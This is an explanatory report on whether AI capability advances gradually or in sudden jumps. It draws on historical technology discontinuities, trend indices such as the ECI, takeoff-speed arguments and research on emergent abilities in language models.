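# Does AI capability grow gradually across many abilities or in sudden jumps?

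## What is a sudden jump in AI capability, and what is gradual progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) capability means what AI systems can do, such as hold a conversation, write software, prove a theorem, or predict the shape of a protein. Forecasters broadly agree that it has grown quickly, but some expect it to keep growing in steps that anyone watching the trend could have predicted, while others expect a single new system to be far more capable than any before it.

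Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden affects how people prepare. A developer that can see an ability coming has time to build tests and safeguards for it. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explicitly assumes that developers will usually have that time. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. A large jump on the way to AGI would also make it easier for one company or government to gain a decisive lead, according to *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* by AI Impacts, a research group that has studied the history of technology for clues about AI.

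### Models, training and tests

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, an algorithm sets the weights by running examples through the model and adjusting them whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower sets of examples, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The processing power used in both stages is called compute. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

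For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by using more compute to train them. Since September 2024, they have also built reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in written steps before answering. These models use more compute to answer each question, and their gains have been clearest in mathematics, coding and science.

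A specialised system, also called narrow AI, does one task or a small family of tasks. The classic example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general-purpose model handles many different tasks, and is usually a large language model, which learns mostly from text. The distinction isn't always clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to several jobs in biology, though most people would call it specialised.

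Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Once the best models score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores level off even if the underlying ability is still improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and finds that models now approach the maximum score within months on tests meant to last for years. Forecasters therefore also use broader scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, places models on a single scale fitted to their scores on dozens of benchmarks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a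 given date.

### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts speaks of a discontinuity when one advance pushes a measure well above what past progress would have led people to expect. It sizes the discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress the advance equals. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the recipe:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last value

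Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, but five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, the jump is zero if a century passes without progress and then the whole century's expected progress arrives at once. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred years or more "large".

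Its first example came from computer chess. Programs' Elo ratings, which they earn by beating other rated players, had climbed steadily for years on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, and AI Impacts identified a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later study of the same list, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. It also found that the Swedish testers had moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time when a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead, so part of the jump came from faster hardware. *ELO progression measured by year*, from the hobbyist site rebel13.nl, uses a different rating list, on which the best program gained 43 points in 2007 and 87 in 2008. The 2008 gain amounts to two years of progress in one year, so on this list the jump is worth only one extra year.

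The same calculation works for general-purpose models. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the ECI has risen by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a model that scores 7 points above the trend is half a year early. To meet the ten-year threshold, it would have to score 140 points above the trend, which is more than the gap between one of the weakest small models of spring 2023 (54 points) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 (162 points). The threshold is very hard to meet in a field that already moves this fast, and a lead of half a year could still matter a great deal to a competitor.

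The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends heavily on which past trend it is compared with. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the ECI, 6.6 points above the previous best model, released twelve weeks earlier. Against a trend of 6 points a year, o1-mini came about ten and a half months early. But between GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2024, the top score had risen by only about 3 points a year, and against that trend o1-mini came two years early. AI Impacts acknowledges that fitting the past trend takes judgement, and it reserves the word "robust" for jumps that clearly break with a well-established trend.

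### Four patterns that people call a jump

The discontinuity just described is a jump in level. The curve steps up once and may then go on at its old pace.

A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the pace of progress. A one-off gain of 7 points on the ECI stays at 7 points, but a rise in pace from 6 to 14 points a year adds 8 points in the first year and 40 after five. Early on, the two are hard to tell apart. AI Impacts starts a new trend only when a second surprising data point follows the first. Whether AI has had a jump, a change of slope or both is still unsettled. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best on three of four measures, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a pace two to three times faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an alternative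 reading of the ECI, in which the line bends in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and rises 90% faster afterwards.

Growth can be fast without breaking from its earlier trend. A quantity that doubles every few months can transform an industry within a few years, even though each new measurement falls on the curve fitted to the earlier ones.

AI Impacts sets aside jumps from zero to the first instance of something, because every measure that starts at zero has one and few of them matter. Its example is the first Xootr scooter, which increased the number of Xootr scooters by the equivalent of infinitely many years of past progress. AI produces many such firsts. A useful check is whether a broader measure with its own history jumped at the same time. The first Xootr did not suddenly change the total number of scooters or the cost of travel.

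### Why continuous need not mean slow

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that writers measure it in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, with a slow one taking decades or centuries and a fast one taking minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though even then the world would be changing faster than at any time in history.

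*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple example in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is fixed at 100 and AI output starts at a little over 1, the yearly totals are 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. Although AI output grows at a constant rate, growth in the total rises from about 2% a year to 100% a year in four years. By Christiano's test, this sequence is right on the border of a slow takeoff.

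Progress can be continuous and still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that forecasts rapid progress without any discontinuity. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year.

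Whether progress counts as smooth also depends on what it is measured against. Google DeepMind assumes that general capability rises fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort could surge, and capability could then jump in calendar time while still rising smoothly with effort. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* adds that how long people have to react depends on the speed of progress in calendar time, however smooth that progress is.

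For these reasons, "continuous takeoff" is a poor name for the gradual view. An S-shaped curve is mathematically continuous, but it is hard to tell from its early part where it will level off. After three or four even steps, the next step of a staircase is easy to predict, even though a staircase is discontinuous. People who argue about takeoff mostly want to know whether future progress will resemble past progress, so "regular" and "irregular" would describe their positions better. The AI Impacts definition largely avoids this problem because it compares each advance with a forecast.

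### One series, several shapes

Whether a series looks smooth depends on how someone plots it. Suppose the longest task an AI system can finish doubles in length every year, starting at one minute.

| Year | Longest task (minutes) | Gain on the year before (minutes) | Doublings so far | Can it finish a one-hour task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |
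| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | No |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 | No |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 6 | Yes |

The same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on how it is measured. If the length of task an AI can complete doubles every year, the number of doublings rises in a straight line, but half of the total increase in minutes comes in the latest year. A pass-or-fail test on a task of fixed length might show failure for five years and then a pass.

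The jump formula has the same problem. A straight line fitted to the minutes up to year 5 rises by an average of 6.2 a year, so the 32 minutes gained in year 6 count as a jump of about four years. If the doubling continued, every new point from year 12 onwards would exceed the ten-year threshold, even though the series still followed the same rule. With an exponential curve instead of a straight line, there are no jumps. Epoch AI deals with this by taking the logarithm of METR's time horizons before it looks for a change of pace. The same problem arises with older technologies. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years under the usual straight-line or exponential trends, but none under a steeper, hyperbolic trend.

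### Three pictures of progress

A jump can also be broad or narrow. Google DeepMind's strategy can still work if sudden gains are rare, moderate and confined to one ability, because a real task usually needs several abilities and the weaker ones limit the system. So it matters whether AI capability is one thing or many, and forecasters think about it in three different ways.

In the simplest view, general ability is a single quantity that rises smoothly. A model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at law and translation, so one index captures most of its ability. On this view, a sudden jump on a single test is probably an artifact of that test.

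Many abilities may also improve at different rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current systems "jagged" because they do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Epoch AI's comparison of four measures partly fits this view. Progress sped up on three, which focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

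In the last picture, leaps are rare. Long stretches of ordinary progress end when a new method, or a specialised system on chips built for its task, moves some measure years ahead of its trend. A smooth record is strong evidence against frequent leaps but much weaker evidence against rare ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting by extending a trend line assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a break.

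These views can overlap, since the average of many uneven abilities may rise smoothly, but they lead to different expectations. If ability is a single quantity, scores on unrelated tests should rise and fall together. If sudden jumps are real, some advances should be far above the trend, whichever reasonable curve is used to fit it.

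## How often have other technologies jumped, and why?

Many technologies have records that go back much further than AI's, and AI Impacts spent several years searching them for jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends (38 in the final tally), from building heights to the number of books produced in a century. Ten events put some measure more than a hundred years ahead of a well-established trend, and five more put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events also put a measure more than ten years ahead, but the earlier data were too sparse or uneven to predict the next point with confidence.

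To extend each trend, AI Impacts assumed that earlier progress had followed a straight line or an exponential curve unless it very clearly had not. The researchers judged by eye how far back that curve went, then took the average pace between its first and last points. The ten large jumps were:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
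| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by any man-made means | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
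| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the five smaller jumps: the iron-hulled warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 jet, some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa.

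Twelve of the 38 trends had large, clear jumps. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress.

### Thresholds on another axis

Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Passenger liners had been getting faster in small steps for about eighty years when, in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the liners' record.

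Planes had become faster gradually before they broke the Atlantic speed record. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it had had enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record, and once they could fly far enough, the record reflected all of those gains at once.

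A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must launch at high speed to travel far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its maximum range is the square of its launch speed divided by the acceleration of gravity. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the first intercontinental missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots horizontally to avoid a jump of a hundred years of progress. At that speed, it would have come down within 300 kilometres. Any missile that could cross the ocean in 1957 therefore had to be more than a century of progress ahead of planes. The Soviet R-7 cut the trip between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

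Grace argues that an observer could have forecast the missile jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and physics determines how fast a missile must go to cross an ocean, so extending the rocket trend to that speed would have given a rough date. The same approach works for planes, using range instead of speed. Someone who followed only the record for Atlantic crossings would have had no warning of either jump. AI can face similar thresholds when a job needs several abilities at once.

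The telegraph partly fits. Telegraphs already worked on land, so people could foresee that a cable would beat ships by a huge margin, but the date was hard to predict. The project took five attempts over nine years, and Grace suspects that the persistence of one backer, Cyrus Field, shifted the date by years. The jump also depends on the length of the message. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took more than a week however many words it carried, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea.

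### New physics

Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend was exponential, and more than 3,000 years if it was linear, so the jump is large either way. AI Impacts attributes its size mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, although the critical mass needed for a chain reaction also looks like another threshold.

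The record of chemical explosives gave no sign of the jump to nuclear weapons. The useful warning appeared in physics journals, only a few years ahead. AI Impacts notes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible. AI Impacts argues in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that by the time anyone understood that a bomb could work, it was already worth building. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, and there were no earlier, cheaper and weaker nuclear bombs from which to see a trend.

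Early atomic bombs did not suddenly make explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton, while each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 with development costs spread over the first nine bombs. The TNT price covers only the explosive material, so it understates the cost of a conventional bomb, but the comparison shows no sign of a sudden gain in value for money. AI Impacts suggests this is because people search hard for small improvements in measures they care a lot about, and usually find them.

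Progress in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, jumped and then continued faster than before. Between 1911 and 1986 the highest known superconducting temperature rose slowly from 4.2 kelvin to around 30, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much warmer. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. That temperature was close to the existing trend, but nobody had expected a ceramic to superconduct at it. The following year a related compound passed 90 kelvin. AI Impacts puts the earlier pace at 0.41 kelvin a year, so the extra 60 kelvin would have taken nearly 150 years at that rate. Afterwards the pace was 5.7 kelvin a year. Nothing in the temperature record before 1986 pointed to the jump, though specialists had about a year's notice from the first ceramic that the old limit might not hold.

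Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, beyond the jump itself.

### Ambition and unusual demand

Some jumps required only somebody who wanted an extreme object, without a threshold or new physics. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Iron construction helped make such a hull possible, but demand for the ship was weak. Its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years, and sold it to a company that used it to lay cables. No one launched a longer ship until 1899.

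The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from about 75 miles away in the First World War, was similarly lopsided. Its shells rose to 42.3 kilometres, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020), whereas a balloon ascent in 1803 had reached 7.3 kilometres. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The Germans used it to frighten Parisians. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building.

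The pyramids look like an older example of a sudden jump. Over seven thousand years, the tallest structures had risen from five metres to thirteen. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century its successors reached 146.5. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. There was strong demand for the George Washington Bridge, which now carries more motor traffic than any other bridge, and a new design theory let its engineers use a far thinner deck.

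Extending the trend would not have predicted any of these jumps. A forecaster would have needed to know what a pharaoh, an army or an engineer was about to pay for. Builders can also push one feature to an extreme by giving up others, as Brunel gave up profit and the German gunners gave up accuracy. In AI Impacts' data, counting the less clear jumps, the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Such trade-offs probably explain part of the difference. By the same reasoning, a score on one AI benchmark should jump more easily than a broad index such as the ECI.

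### How much depends on judgment

AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in 32% of the trends it studied. Its researchers treat this as a loose upper bound for technology in general because they had searched specifically for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, then studied the cases for which they could find data.

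The formula can also give meaningless results when there are few early data points. On the Atlantic data, it gives a jump of 1,465 years for 1493, because Columbus crossed faster on his second voyage than on his first. AI Impacts attributes the faster crossing to chance, the crew's experience and their knowledge of where they were going, and does not count the jump as robust. Grace expects more work to change many details, but would be surprised if the list of clear jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

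Changing the measure can shrink a jump or remove it. The ship Great Eastern was only about 40 years ahead of the trend when measured by length rather than weight, according to Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*. Altitude records for objects contain six jumps of more than ten years, but AI Impacts (2022) found only one for altitudes reached by people, a 23-year jump from Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight.

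So can changing the curve. The hyperbola that removes the Royal Navy's jumps also removes nearly all of the Great Eastern's. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) it has the form

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants fitted to past ships. The part in the inner brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives a ship of infinite size. Against this curve the Great Eastern's 416-year lead in tonnage falls to 11 years, but 11 years was the largest lead that any ship could have had in 1858. A curve that expects infinite ships within a decade can absorb almost anything, so its fit to the last few ships means little. Its fit to the warships of 1795 to 1852 is better evidence. They came well before the supposed infinity, and a steadily accelerating trend accounts for them without any jumps.

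### A count from a neutral list

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes, to avoid choosing cases because they jumped. Sempere read up on each one and judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps, or 24% of the technologies, as big. He assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests, which leaves 4 in 50, rounded to about 10%. Among technologies that had a big jump, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it was older. The chance of a big jump is therefore roughly 1% per year for a technology that has one at some point, and 0.1% for a technology picked at random.

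The list is fairer than AI Impacts', but the judgments are less careful. Sempere rated most of the technologies after reading little more than their Wikipedia entries, and he warns that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. An AI Impacts researcher replied that a broad entry such as "robotics" covers many technologies, so a jump somewhere within it is weak evidence about the odds for any one trend. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, clear jump, with a chance of about 2% each year if one is coming. He says he did not make this change in a principled way, so the figure is best read as a hunch.

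Another reader doubted the whole exercise, arguing that a few specialists may have seen European ships develop gradually, but the ships' arrival was abrupt for Tokugawa Japan. Sempere answered that his method can allow for this. He counted radar as a jump even though it improved a little with each of several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast that German submarines quickly became much less effective.

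### Frequent bursts in electronic components

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that jumps are rare. M'Hamdi and Jeong used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components to track 29 hand-picked capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the value that only the best 1% of new products beat, and defined the frontier as the best such value so far. They counted a year as an advance if the frontier improved by more than about 26%, and grouped consecutive advances into one episode. Of 63 episodes, 49 (78%) lasted a single observed year. In the three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average.

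The 78% figure stays between 72% and 83% over a wide range of cutoffs. But the study's design favours bursts. A frontier defined as the best value so far can only stay flat or step up. Years with too few products are dropped, so a gain that built up over several years can appear in one. Each three-year window starts with a large gain by definition, which raises the first year's share. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they did not compare their data with what smooth progress would look like under the same rules. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the pattern the rules created.

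They also tried to predict which year would bring the next advance, using a larger set of 204 capabilities. Adding twenty facts about the market, such as competition among manufacturers, to the frontier's history made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. In this industry, at least, knowing that many products were catching up with the leader did not help predict the next advance.

Bursts can be common while large jumps are rare, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a component's performance doubles every fourth year and stands still in between. Each doubling is a one-year episode, so M'Hamdi and Jeong's method would count all of the component's episodes as bursts. AI Impacts' formula would show no jumps, because each doubling brings four years of progress four years after the last one. Bursts and large jumps also differ greatly in size. For a component that normally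 improves by 10% a year, a 26% gain in one year is less than a year and a half ahead of schedule. A ten-year jump would require performance to nearly triple in that year, and a hundred-year jump would require a roughly 15,000-fold increase.

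## Do individual abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

AI developers can train small models before paying for a large one. If each ability grows steadily with model size, tests on the small models should give a fair indication of what the large one will be able to do. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities grow that way.

### Smooth error, uneven scores

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures prediction error: the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers add compute, data or parameters (another name for the weights). For models that learn from the same amount of text, a common form is

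loss = floor + (N₀ ÷ N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, the floor is error that no model of this kind can remove, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to past models. If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the removable error by about 21%. Curves like this have held while scale grew more than ten-million-fold. They are still only patterns in past data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out, and they could fail at scales that nobody has tried.

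Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, but most people want to know something narrower, such as whether a model can add. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected published results in which scores on specific tasks did not improve smoothly as loss does. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In most of its examples, researchers showed a model a few solved problems and asked it to solve a new one, with no further training.

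OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, while the 13-billion-parameter model did far better. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many clearly beat chance. GPT-3 failed at every size on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with much the same design, later scored above chance.

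These thresholds moved as training improved. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters succeeded where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size had not. At first, training models to follow written instructions helped only those with about 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got it to work at 11 billion. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the data and training method as well as the ability.

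### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy on each step multiplied by itself ten times:

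| Accuracy on each step | Correct steps out of ten, on average | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model must get all ten steps of a task right, improving its accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% barely changes its success rate. Improving from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about a third to nine tenths, even though the model gets less than one extra step right on average. On longer tasks, the sharp rise comes at even higher per-step accuracy. At 99% per step, a model completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time.

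Small tests and large gaps between model sizes make improvement look more sudden. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering each question correctly will usually score zero on a hundred questions, as if it had no ability. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a steep but continuous improvement between those two would look like a jump.

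Schaeffer and colleagues had these models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, scores for answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest model size. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, performance improved steadily with model size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance when only perfect answers counted.

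Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of Wei and colleagues' examples. Over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. This figure is informative because BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, not only these two. The researchers then created jumps on purpose. A family of image models got steadily better at recognising handwritten characters, but seemed to gain the ability abruptly when a point required several correct answers in a row.

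Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit could explain every jump, because jumps also appear on tasks where the model just picks an option. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply. If the probability a model gives the right option rises from 26% to 34% while its favourite wrong option stays at 30%, its score on that question goes from zero to one. They did not claim to explain every case, though, and wrote that large models may still have emergent abilities.

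### A threshold in the loss

Some thresholds remain under gentler scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two sets of mathematics word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

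On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can rise gradually, and still found the threshold. They then tried the Brier score, one of the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. The score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues found that the scores before the threshold were no better than 0.75, so the improvement could have come from the model becoming less confident.

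This is good evidence that some abilities really start late. It is weaker evidence for a jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2, which is a change of slope. The 2.2 threshold is not universal, since the loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens.

### Rules learned all at once

More abrupt changes appear within a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of results generated by simple mathematical rules. In some runs, the network memorised its training examples but still did no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, its accuracy on new examples rose to 100%. They called this grokking.

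Grokking depends heavily on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch in how errors on training examples and new ones change with the overall size of the weights. Using that idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the mathematical tasks where it was first seen. Large language models also differ from the models in these experiments, because they usually train on too much text to memorise it all. Du and colleagues suggest that a model may still master one pattern, such as addition, long before it fits the rest of its data.

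In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed language models learning simple skills abruptly. They studied models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using copies saved throughout training. In one test, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right next token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually less than 1% of the training run apart. A strict pass mark can't have caused this, because the probability itself jumped.

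Baherwani and colleagues also found what had changed inside the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention to select which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and the leap came when several parts of this mechanism learned to select the right place in the sequence. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version gained most of the skill too. In a separate artificial task, a model given the correct pattern from the start learned smoothly and almost at once, so the slow part of learning these skills was learning which earlier tokens to select.

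### Many small steps in one smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why models' overall loss falls smoothly even if they learn some skills abruptly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that the model learns the most frequently used pieces first.

Suppose the second most common piece is needed a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and the nth 1/n² as often. If each missing piece adds error in proportion to how often it is needed, the error left after learning n pieces is roughly proportional to 1/n. A model that learns ten times as many pieces therefore has about a tenth of the error, which is the kind of smooth power law that researchers observe. Learning the hundredth piece removes less than a hundredth of one percent of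 the original error, too little to notice on the loss curve, but it makes a task that depends on that piece go from impossible to possible.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data, and tentatively found that the pieces they could identify in real language models had roughly the spread of frequencies the theory predicts. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel, which would make each step less abrupt. Either way, a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden gains in particular skills.

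### The same training, different luck

Training starts from random weights, set by a number called a seed. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so they rarely learn how much the seed affected the result. To measure this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their seeds.

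At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly steadily, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size may well see the two smaller models fail and the largest succeed, and conclude that the largest size made the skill possible, even though the middle size had a 50% chance of learning it.

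Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the two groups. They switched to a continuous score based on the model's worst error on any single token, and the groups remained. The researchers did find one sharp threshold in model size. Models below it never succeeded, but as soon as models had three layers, or two attention units per layer, some runs did very well. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

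The pattern also appeared when they scrambled the final layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. A model three times larger learned the format in every run.

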